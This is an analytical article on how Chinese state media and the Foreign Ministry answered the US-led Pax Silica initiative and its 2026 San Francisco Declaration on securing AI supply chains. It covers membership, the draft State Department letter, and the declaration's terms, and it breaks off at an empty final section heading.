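# Chinese state media response to the Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration

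## Pax Silica and Science and Technology Daily

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partner governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting the sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains behind artificial intelligence. Nine days later the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a reply by Zhang Mengran (2026), *正听丨《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (roughly, "The San Francisco Declaration cannot hold back open cooperation on AI"). Zhang argued that the pact sorted countries into camps and could not work.

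The dispute predates the San Francisco Declaration and goes back to Pax Silica, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate partner countries on AI supply chains.

### The AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI, including minerals, energy, chips, data centers, models and shipping. A single chip can cross many borders before it is used. For example, a mine in Australia might supply the minerals, and an American company without its own factories might design the chip. A manufacturer in South Korea might then print the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, perhaps from the Dutch firm ASML. A packaging plant in the Philippines might enclose the bare chip and fit its electrical contacts, and a ship might carry the finished part through the Panama Canal to a data center on another continent.

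Trouble at any one of these stops can delay the rest, and the companies involved may not anticipate it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made this point in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a talk at the Washington think tank. He said a chip company sends off its designs and gets a product back without necessarily knowing where the minerals came from. According to Helberg, companies began to care only after China imposed export controls, which limit the sale of specified goods or technology abroad.

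Washington also uses export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* recounts that the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier and objected to being kept a generation behind. The second Trump administration withdrew the scheme. Pax Silica has no tiers, and it covers minerals, energy, manufacturing, computing and networks together, whereas earlier American efforts handled each with a different group of countries.

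### The launch and the founding declaration

Helberg designed Pax Silica and runs it. Before joining the State Department in October 2025, Helberg served on a US congressional commission on China and wrote *The Wires of War*, a book about technology and the global struggle for power. At Hudson, Helberg divided the initiative's work into membership, policy and projects, and said private companies would do most of the building while governments removed regulatory hurdles and settled the terms. One idea for discussion among members was "dependency caps", limits on reliance on outside suppliers that would fall over time.

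The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that Pax Silica was about AI from the start, with chips as one part of it, and that the State Department never described it as a semiconductor alliance. Much of the Indian press took it for one, and the name does suggest a project about silicon.

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is just over a page long and does not mention China. Its signatories state that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and building ties with reliable suppliers who follow fair market practices. They acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", but do not commit to such cooperation. They promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy.

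The text defines none of these terms. Nearly seven weeks after the launch, Helberg told the Hudson audience that members still needed a shared understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He gave the example of waking up to a headline that a foreign military now owned a partner's biggest port.

The signatories' complaints implicitly refer to China. They object to overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), and Helberg attributed a long habit of dumping to "a country" he did not name. Officially, the initiative has no target. At the launch, the State Department called it a partnership that was "not about isolating others", The Tribune reported, and Helberg insisted at Hudson that it was "not a China strategy". Reporters have mostly been skeptical. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward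 AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China. Both descriptions can be true, because a government can want sturdier supply chains in general and still be concerned mainly about one supplier.

The declaration is not binding. It uses verbs such as "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and its firmest promise, on access for trusted partners, is only that the signatories "will endeavor". It has no deadline, budget or secretariat, and no procedure for dealing with a member that ignores the others. Any obligations must come from elsewhere, mainly from separate agreements between Washington and individual partners. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls this a hub-and-spoke model, with the United States as the hub, and considers its flexibility a strength. Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges that critics find it non-binding,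 unfocused and centered on the United States. Writing after the June 2026 summit, Bean could cite only a few tangible results, including a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed AI goods through Panama's ports and customs.

### How many members, and when

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ, partly because some include governments that attended without signing. The most useful baseline is *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, which counts only signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration. By that count, Pax Silica had seven founders in December 2025 and 25 signatories by August 2026.

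| Date | Signatories | Who had joined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | ITIF |
| Late January 2026 | 9 | Qatar, the UAE | Hudson Institute |
| Spring 2026 | 11 | India, Sweden | Atlantic Council |
| August 2026 | 25 | Fourteen more, including the EU | ITIF |

The Atlantic Council dates all eleven of its listed signatories to the December launch, but two of them, Qatar and the UAE, signed in January. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, the United Kingdom* lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders. The Netherlands took part in the launch but was still declining to sign in the spring, despite American requests.

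Most of the growth came in the months before the second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, where Helberg announced nine new parties. One was presumably the European Union, since the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) bears the same date. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* put the membership that day at 24 countries, and its list now included the Netherlands, along with Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Bean also counts 24 countries, then adds the EU and Taiwan. ITIF's figure of 25 matches the 24 countries plus the EU, without Taiwan.

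That fits Taiwan's earlier position. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan as a guest at the launch, along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. In the spring, the Atlantic Council still described it as a partner that had not signed. Taiwan therefore seems to take part without being a signatory, a distinction that matters to Beijing, which claims the island as Chinese territory.

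Thirty-five economies signed the separate AI Opportunity statement at the June summit, but signing it did not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten governments as signatories. All ten were among the eleven that belonged to Pax Silica in the spring. Sweden, the eleventh, did not sign, and neither did any of the fourteen governments that joined later.

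### The newspaper

Science and Technology Daily (Keji Ribao) first appeared on 1 January 1986 as China Science and Technology News and took its present title a year later. The Chinese government runs the paper, which The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, calls the official outlet of the Ministry of Science and Technology. In a message for its thirtieth anniversary, Science and Technology Daily (2016) similarly described itself as the Party and state's main front for science publicity. Its management promised to rely on and serve the country's science authorities, and to uphold the principle that politicians run newspapers. The paper's intended readers, according to the message, are government, industry, universities, research institutes and users of technology, which makes it a trade paper of sorts for people who work in Chinese science or administer it.

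Xi Jinping sent Science and Technology Daily a letter for its fortieth anniversary. According to Xinhua's *Xi Congratulates Science and Technology Daily on Its 40th Anniversary* (2026), he credited the paper with promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy, and reporting discoveries. He told it to tell the story of Chinese innovation well, reflect the views of scientists, and rally support for self-reliance in science and technology. Science and Technology Daily's *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026) records that the science minister, Yin Hejun, read the letter aloud at a ceremony in Beijing and added his own instructions. Given these tasks, the paper was likely to take a position on an American plan for technology supply chains.

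In 2018, eight years before it dismissed Pax Silica as futile, Science and Technology Daily ran a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China could not make well enough for itself and had to import. Its journalists named the foreign suppliers and described what would happen if they cut China off. They also reported that Chinese firms often bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged the series a notable exception among state media, which rarely discuss such weaknesses in detail.

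The paper's English site has a different audience. Its "Cooperation" and "Experts in China" sections suggest that it is meant for foreign scientists and partner institutions. The site published English versions of the reply to the San Francisco Declaration under "Insight", its commentary section.

### How much a signed commentary counts

Beijing commits itself more firmly through some channels than others. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's answer to a question is the government's position. The nearest newspaper equivalent is an editorial in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's own paper. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *People's Daily*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, both Chinese and foreign readers treat these editorials as authoritative statements of policy. The paper's commentaries and opinion pieces also need approval but carry less authority. As a special case, the paper publishes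 some commentaries on foreign affairs under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats as an official diplomatic voice.

Other outlets are harder to interpret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* compares People's Daily with Global Times, a combative tabloid in the same group that has to earn its own money. Global Times gets its general direction from the state propaganda system but also needs an audience, so an attack on a foreign country in its pages is a less clear signal of what the government intends than the same words in People's Daily.

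These accounts do not cover Science and Technology Daily, so its place in the order has to be inferred. It lacks the tabloid's commercial motive, and it answers to a ministry responsible for science, not foreign policy. Zhang's commentary carries a personal byline, but it quotes the Foreign Ministry's position and builds on it, which roughly fits how Chinese newsrooms work. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, describes how publicity officials message editors about what to avoid, and how local media wait for Xinhua, People's Daily and the state broadcaster CCTV to lead on major topics. It is therefore reasonable to assume that nothing in the commentary displeased Beijing. But not every argument in it is necessarily a government position, and its confidence is not evidence of what officials privately think.

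The response also seems unhurried. The column in *Science and Technology Daily* appeared after nine days. By contrast, when state media had yet to react to a report on human rights in Xinjiang, the China Media Project's *When War Isn't War* expected a torrent of commentaries within 24 to 48 hours, perhaps including one by Zhong Sheng.

### "Small circle"

Zhang's sharpest phrase comes from the Foreign Ministry. As Zhang reports it, the ministry's position is that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines around it or form a closed and exclusive "small circle" (*xiao quanzi*). The term means a clique in everyday speech, and Chinese diplomats regularly use it to criticize groups of states that exclude others. Xi used it in a January 2021 address to the World Economic Forum, where he also warned against a new Cold War and against decoupling, the deliberate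 cutting of trade and technology links between economies.

Translators vary the expression, so English readers can miss how fixed it is. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the English version of Zhang's commentary in Science and Technology Daily, uses "exclusive blocs". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published a day later in the same newspaper, uses the literal "small circle".

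By the summer of 2026, the "small" half of the label no longer described Pax Silica well, as membership had more than tripled in eight months. The charge of exclusiveness is stronger, and Beijing is not alone in making it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that others have called the initiative a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. At Hudson, Helberg described members as "the countries that we trust". The founding declaration does not bar China from signing, but it sets out no way to apply and no test of trustworthiness that an outsider could try to pass.

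## Chinese objections to Pax Silica, December 2025 to October 2026

Beijing's early response to Pax Silica was mild. On 12 December 2025, an AFP reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about an American agreement with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others. AFP described it as a rare earths pact meant to ensure that countries developing AI would not depend on China. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered in two sentences at the end of the briefing. He said he had "noted the report" and that countries should follow market principles, compete fairly and keep global supply chains stable (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, 2025).

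The ministry's transcript of Guo's remarks is time-stamped 7:24 pm in Beijing, or 6:24 am in Washington. If the founders signed on 12 December, the date ITIF gives, Guo was responding to advance reports and had probably not seen the declaration. He named neither the United States nor Pax Silica, and used none of the criticisms that later became routine, such as "small circle". His call for fair competition also resembles the founding declaration, whose signatories want suppliers that follow fair market practices.

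On 5 June 2026, nearly three weeks before the second Pax Silica summit, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about Western coverage of the AI rivalry between China and the United States. She called AI "a new frontier for all humanity", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She said big countries should not own the technology and rivalry should not dominate it. She then listed China's contributions, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, its 2023 statement of principles.

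### The EU joins

Chinese media made a more specific argument about the European Union's accession, that joining could weaken Europe's independence. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in Global Times on 25 June as the summit opened in Washington, quoted Ding Chun, director of the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai. Earlier that month, Global Times had run an analyst's warning that joining could undermine Europe's "strategic autonomy", its ability to act without depending on other powers.

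Ding said that within Pax Silica, Europe might face American rules on chips and AI equipment that apply to companies outside the United States, and that Washington could press it to buy more American products. He argued that this would make European industry less competitive and less able to develop in the long run. He also doubted that the arrangement would last, because he thought the United States puts its own interests first and does not treat allies as equals.

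The headline presents the loss of independence as a consequence of joining, but Ding warned that Europe would lose autonomy only if it deepened its dependence on American technology and also shut China out of AI and chips. Signing the declaration obliges it to do neither. The European Commission had confirmed that the text was not legally binding and would not interfere with the EU's own decisions, which Ding cited as proof that Pax Silica was a geopolitical gesture rather than an enforceable institution. But if the declaration cannot be enforced, any constraints on Europe would have to come from elsewhere, such as American export law or later agreements with Washington. Ding did not explain how membership would make those harder to resist.

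The article's best support came from within the EU. Tao cited a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's plans for "tech sovereignty". Those plans aim to reduce dependence on outside suppliers, which include Chinese firms as well as American ones.

Another Chinese scholar took European independence less seriously. Two weeks earlier, Wang (2026) reported in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* that a Chinese academic expected middle powers, influential countries other than the US and China, to rely on one of the two for their technology. The academic called these countries the "core markets" in the competition and advised Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to them. This was one scholar's advice, not government policy, but it is hard to reconcile with Ding's concern for European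 autonomy, since a Europe that could not do without Chinese products would not be autonomous either.

Tao's article also contained two arguments that Chinese media used again in August. Xiang Ligang, head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Global Times that a country without enough industrial capability could not build a stable supply chain by excluding China, and would only raise its costs. Unnamed analysts said that exclusive "small circles" had already failed to stop China's technological progress. As evidence of China's openness, Tao cited a supply chain fair then under way in Beijing, with 676 companies and organizations from 85 countries and regions. The turnout suggests that many firms still want to do business with China, but is weak evidence about whether restrictions on advanced chips work.

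On 16 July, spokesperson Lin Jian said China strongly opposed technological blockades in AI, according to *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

### The AI Opportunity statement

The summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the AI Opportunity statement). The State Department published the list of its 35 signatories on 26 June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

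Besides regulation, the signatories agreed to cooperate on trusted semiconductor supply chains, research energy and critical minerals together, and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). They would also explore jointly exporting AI "stacks", which are complete packages of the hardware, software and networks needed to run AI.

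The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in the copy held by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is worded as softly as the Pax Silica Declaration. In its opening, the signatories "affirm a shared vision" and "express our desire" for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship. The ministry's account of the summit, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), describes the wider initiative as cooperation among "like-minded countries" to strengthen AI supply chains. Governments could sign on these terms without giving up anything they were doing with China, and at least one, Kazakhstan, seems to have understood it that way.

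### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning all 35 signatories not to join competing initiatives. Reuters based its report on the draft and an American official who spoke anonymously. TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished it.

The drafters urged governments to "choose deliberately" on AI, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, not a subscription, and said a country could not combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body Xi Jinping had launched in July, although the drafters did not mention China. Countries that joined both would be excluded from the American-led coalition, whose members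 can take part in shared investments in AI projects. Reuters did not report how much exclusion could cost them.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese initiative. In June Washington had presented it as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and a source of critical minerals. The anonymous official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China had designed to promote a competing one. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, saw the letter as an attempt to end this kind of hedging and thought Kazakhstan's position might soon become untenable.

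The draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, but it relied on the commitment in the Pax Silica Declaration, which only about two dozen governments had signed. It would therefore have treated around ten recipients as bound by a declaration they had not signed. Even for members, a non-binding declaration is a weak legal basis for demanding exclusivity.

Washington does not appear to have sent the letter. Reuters could not establish when the State Department planned to send it or whether officials would change it first, and the draft had no date. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described the letter as unsent on 17 August, and two days later the Foreign Ministry in Beijing was asked about a letter Washington "plans to send".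 No later report seems to show that it was sent. The State Department may have dropped the idea or conveyed it privately, and the 35 governments would have learned from the leak alone what some American officials wanted.

### Chinese replies to the draft

The first Chinese response appeared in the Reuters report, where a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington said China opposed politicizing trade and technology, and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Within two days, Global Times and China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, had published longer attacks.

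In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, published in the English edition of Global Times on 16 August, Qi and Yin (2026) wrote that the United States was "reportedly pressuring dozens of countries". This treated a draft letter as though Washington had already acted on it, although later in the article they repeated Reuters' caveat about when it would be sent. Their main source was Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who said Washington wanted to draw a "digital curtain" and split the world market in two. Li predicted two sets of AI standards and two groups of applications, with the whole world paying for the duplication. He argued that an American ultimatum was bound to fail because most countries want room to make their own choices.

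The article's most concrete example, which was unrelated to the letter, came from a Wall Street Journal report. Qi and Yin cited the report as saying that Apple, faced with a shortage of memory chips and soaring prices, was testing chips from two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, while the Trump administration did not want it to buy them. Apple's chief operating officer would not confirm the tests but said the company had to "look at all options". The example shows how shutting out Chinese suppliers can hurt an American company when supplies are short. But it involves American pressure on one American buyer and does not show what the 35 signatories would lose by staying out of a Chinese-led organization.

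The Chinese-language Global Times published a different version on 17 August, by Tang Ya and Qi Xijia, who had also worked on the English article. Chinese experts told the newspaper that the American plan reeked of technological bullying. The news site Phoenix later reprinted the article beneath a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, Wang and Shen's *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗* (2026; roughly, "Foreign Ministry: China firmly opposes taking sides and camp confrontation over AI").

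The first expert Tang and Qi quoted was Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry's research institute. Zhou argued that Pax Silica supplies the core framework of security controls and supply chain barriers, and that the AI Opportunity statement repackages it in softer language, using the idea of "trusted partners" to build a closed circle around American AI technology. He called the either-or demand irrational, saying that AI is still a young field in which no country, including China and the United States, can balance development and safety on its own.

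Zhou's reading has some merit, since the State Department's drafters also conflated the two texts when they proposed holding the statement's signatories to the declaration. But he gave little weight to the parts of the statement on regulation, venture capital and research, which might appeal to countries for reasons unrelated to China.

Hu Qimu, deputy secretary-general of a Chinese forum on the digital and industrial economies, appeared in both editions. In English he said the two economies complement one another because American companies invest heavily in algorithms but need industrial uses to make money from them, which China's large manufacturing sector offers. In Chinese he warned that if AI split into parallel markets, the blockade would force China to build an AI industry that relied less on Western technology, which would hurt American and multinational companies in the long run.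 The emphasis thus shifted from foreign companies' need for China in the English edition to China's ability to manage with less from abroad, if forced, in the Chinese one. The two points are compatible, since American firms could lose an important market while China endured a difficult transition, but neither version has much on how that transition would hurt China.

Hu also told Chinese readers that Washington would struggle to win over its allies. That was a bold prediction in August, when Pax Silica had more than twice as many signatories as in the spring. But giving up Chinese partners would be much harder for a government than signing a non-binding declaration. The draft letter would have tested whether members were willing to give up those partners.

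China Daily's *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026), an editorial of 16 August, argued that countries have a right to choose their own partners and that the United States would alienate them by denying it. The newspaper accused Washington of weaponizing technological competition and warned that US barriers would eventually cut American companies off from the exchange that innovation needs. It contrasted this approach with China's support for the United Nations, open-source models and training for developing countries.

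Reuters had noted in its report that China used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war and that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. Neither fact justifies an American ultimatum, but both make it harder to present China simply as the open side.

On 19 August, Lin Jian responded for the Foreign Ministry that all countries could choose partners to suit their own conditions and needs, according to *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), the English version by the state news agency Xinhua, published in People's Daily. Lin said that China firmly opposed taking sides and "camp-based confrontation", and asked all parties to give up zero-sum thinking and respect each country's "digital sovereignty", a state's right to govern data, networks and technology within its borders. This was Beijing's strongest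 argument, because it addressed the draft letter's demands without relying on any claim about costs or China's technical progress.

The Chinese text, as Wang and Shen reported it, opens with a sentence that Xinhua's English version leaves out, in which Lin called AI the shared product of human wisdom and a precious asset of all humanity. CCTV also described the question more vaguely than Xinhua did, as one about American requirements for signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. A Chinese viewer who had not followed the Reuters story might not have realized that the question concerned a letter, or that the letter had not been sent.

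### The Panama pilot

On 10 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a planned pilot in Panama, one of the countries that joined Pax Silica in June. The reporter cited accounts of a private press briefing at the US embassy in Panama, according to Wan (2026) in *外交部：地缘政治算计不利于全球南方实现技术发展* (roughly, "Foreign Ministry: geopolitical calculation hinders technological development in the Global South"). American officials had reportedly presented the pilot as the world's first platform for certifying and tracing goods in the AI supply chain, and said it had reached the evaluation stage.

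The platform would check the origin and route of goods such as semiconductors, critical minerals and AI equipment, and whether they complied with the rules. The reporter added that media commentators saw it as a way for Washington to control technology supply chains and contain China. Guo Jiakun replied that AI concerned the common welfare of humanity, and that closed and exclusive "small circles" and geopolitical calculation would not help the Global South advance technologically. He said China wanted to work with Latin American and Caribbean countries on a fair system for governing AI.

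Guo gave a general answer that did not address the disputed question of how the platform would work or ask for its certification criteria. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, describes what is apparently the same project as a way to speed AI goods through Panama's ports and customs. Both descriptions could be accurate. If officials let certified cargo through with fewer checks, uncertified cargo is at a disadvantage. The effect on Chinese exporters would depend largely on who writes the criteria and whether those exporters could meet them. A neutral system could save Panama's ports time and money, but one that rejected goods because they contained Chinese components would support the commentators' suspicion.

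Guo used much of the same language four days later, when he responded to calls by the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he again said AI bears on the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development "for good and for all". He added that fear-mongering and confrontation served no one's interest. The embassy had said much the same about the draft letter a month earlier.

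### Xie Feng's appeal to Washington

Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the United States in late September changed China's tone, at least toward Washington. In a Newsweek interview published on 30 September, Chinese ambassador Xie Feng urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI. He said competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

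Xie said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during the visit, planned another round for November and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These agreements gave him reason to be conciliatory, and he called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. In June, Mao had called it a "new frontier" for humanity as a whole.

### Recurring phrases and changing audiences

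Officials reused many of the same phrases. Mao, Lin and Guo all presented AI as something that belongs to or benefits everyone, and Lin in August and Guo in September both called for a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance. Guo's two September answers show how easily the ministry could apply a sentence about Pax Silica to a different dispute, so the phrases alone are weak evidence of how closely officials had studied the initiative. The arguments that accompanied the phrases are more informative because they changed with the audience.

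| Argument | Who made it | Main audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining could cost Europe its autonomy | Ding Chun, June | Europeans | Tao |
| Excluding China raises costs | Xiang Ligang, June | Pax Silica members and companies | Tao |
| Splitting AI markets hurts American firms | Hu Qimu, August | Chinese readers | Wang and Shen |
| Countries may choose their own partners | Lin Jian, August | The 35 signatories | People's Daily |
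| Small circles hold back poorer countries | Guo Jiakun, September | The Global South, especially Latin America | Wan |
| The two powers should cooperate on AI | Xie Feng, September | Washington | ChinaTechNews |

The appeals to Europe and to the signatories are based on a country's freedom to decide for itself. The appeal to the Global South is based on development and presents China as the partner that would share the technology. Xie's appeal to Washington is harder to reconcile with Mao's claim in June that AI should not belong to the major powers, because Xie treats the two largest, the United States and China, as the natural pair to manage AI's risks. The governments of Panama or Kazakhstan might reasonably wonder how much say they would have in that arrangement.

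Academics, industry figures and newspaper editors, rather than officials, predicted that Washington would fail, that costs would rise and that pressure would make China more self-reliant. In their answers on the launch, the draft letter and Panama, the ministry's spokespeople kept to principles that would be hard to disprove and avoided disputing any particular clause of the Pax Silica Declaration.

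By November, the ministry had already stated most of its position. Lin had described AI as humanity's common wealth in August, and Guo had referred to a closed and exclusive "small circle" when answering a question on Panama. Mao Ning combined the two ideas on 16 November, the day after the San Francisco Declaration.

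## The declaration of 15 November and the Foreign Ministry's reply

The document that prompted Mao's answer is titled the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, though most reports shorten the name. Ten governments signed it on 15 November at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat, which Helberg convened in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency ANI, describes the contents at some length and draws on the State Department's press release.

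The new declaration defines sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, which the founding one had left open. This is probably its most important addition.

### What the signatories want to protect

The declaration defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials, components, production inputs, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains. They include anything that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage", if that actor acquired it by theft or any other means.

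This is very broad. "Knowledge" could cover what an experienced engineer remembers after changing jobs. The mention of economic leverage also extends the category beyond technology with an obvious military use. A refined mineral that contains no secrets might still qualify if whoever controlled the supply could halt other countries' factories.

Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services. ANI's list includes ports, terminals, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that companies use to coordinate shipments. The signatories are worried about disruption, hostile control and "unauthorised exposure of data". A port crane that sent cargo records to its foreign manufacturer could therefore be a problem even if it worked normally.

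The signatories also want to reduce excessive dependencies by finding additional trusted suppliers. They object to economic coercion and to "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that American and allied officials often use for Chinese subsidies and other state support. Much of this repeats the founding text.

The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* called a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The San Francisco Declaration added that economic security is fundamental to national security. This addition may matter more than it seems to, because governments can usually cite national security to justify restrictions that they would struggle to defend as economic policy. It gives officials who want to block a sale or an investment a stronger argument.

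### The five working groups and the question of legal force

The signatories proposed five working groups to turn these aims into practical cooperation. According to Times of Oman, they would cover:

- policy frameworks that favor innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors of the economy
- supply chain cooperation across the whole AI technology stack
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs
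- the security and resilience of AI itself

The first two have little to do with China and continue the pro-growth agenda of the AI Opportunity statement. The fourth is the hardest to interpret. In law, a "safe harbor" protects companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions, but the signatories may have meant actual ports, since their list of critical infrastructure includes terminals.

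A security hub might do something similar to Pax Pass, a platform Helberg announced at the June summit for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. This is apparently the pilot that a reporter asked Guo Jiakun about in September. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that the platform would combine advance approval and faster processing with cargo verification and an AI system for assessing risk. Helberg said this would "reduce friction" for "trusted partners". A working group could extend the same model to other ports, although ANI does not say this is the plan.

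The declaration creates few obligations, if any. ANI wrote that the signatories were "committing" to cooperate, but the passages it quoted contain no specific duties. In one, the signatories affirm that everyone's vigilance makes each of them safer, and they call themselves "aligned partners". This resembles the language of a military alliance, but it includes no promise to act when a member is in trouble. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also notes that the document imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

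Suppose a foreign company offered to buy a container terminal in Singapore. The terminal would probably count as critical infrastructure, and Washington could argue that its sale concerned every signatory, because they had called protecting such assets "a shared endeavour". Singapore would still decide under its own law. If it approved the sale, it would disappoint its partners but would not seem to break any provision.

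The declaration could therefore affect Chinese companies mainly through national laws. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their existing policies against "undue access, influence or control", and the shared definitions could help them coordinate. If all ten governments wrote similar categories into their export controls and foreign investment rules, a Chinese buyer rejected by one of them would have fewer alternatives. That would be a serious restriction, but each government would have to adopt it separately, and the declaration does not require any of them to do so.

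Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks how governments would finance and oversee them. A single advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars, so the fund could perhaps pay for inspections, studies and pilot projects, but not for much new manufacturing.

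### Who signed and who did not

The United States signed the declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the European Union nor any of its member states signed.

Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission, acting for the EU, had already joined Pax Silica, so they were the obvious candidates to sign later. They do not seem to have signed by early December, since Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December. This is weak evidence, because the site may have repeated the figure from November.

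It is also unclear whether the Europeans chose to wait or were not invited. The event's name suggests that Helberg meant it for early members, which would explain why most of the governments that joined in the summer were absent. But India, Qatar and the UAE signed in San Francisco although none was a founder in December 2025, and Sweden, which had joined by the spring, did not sign.

Pax Silica as a whole had grown too large for the label "small circle", but only ten of its 25 signatories signed this stricter text. That helped Beijing's argument a little, because a critic could now describe an inner circle within the larger one. Nothing in ANI's account suggests, however, that the other fifteen are barred from joining it.

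### The American case

Helberg had explained the thinking behind Pax Silica well before the retreat. In a speech reported in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he said the main question about AI was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible". He said the rest of the world would have to depend on whoever controlled them, and warned that "dependency is vulnerability".

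In 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks during the Iran war, which put supply chains around the world at risk. This gave Helberg an example of disruption that did not involve China. In March, when he announced a consortium of investors for Pax Silica, he said the crisis had been a learning moment for AI, The National reports. The crisis supports the declaration's emphasis on ports and energy, because a data center needs power and parts whatever causes an interruption.

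On the San Francisco Declaration, the State Department argued that no country could secure the foundations of AI alone. It said the members were turning their principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

If dependency is vulnerability, as Helberg says, a country that replaces Chinese suppliers with American ones is still vulnerable, but to a different government. Ding Chun had made much the same point about Europe in June. Helberg would presumably answer that trusted partners do not exploit each other's dependence, and the signatories did promise one another mutually beneficial access to new technologies. The value of that promise depends on whether they believe Washington would keep supplying them during a dispute. India, Singapore and the UAE have some reason to wonder, since the Biden administration put all three in the second tier of its AI Diffusion Framework.

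### Is it about China?

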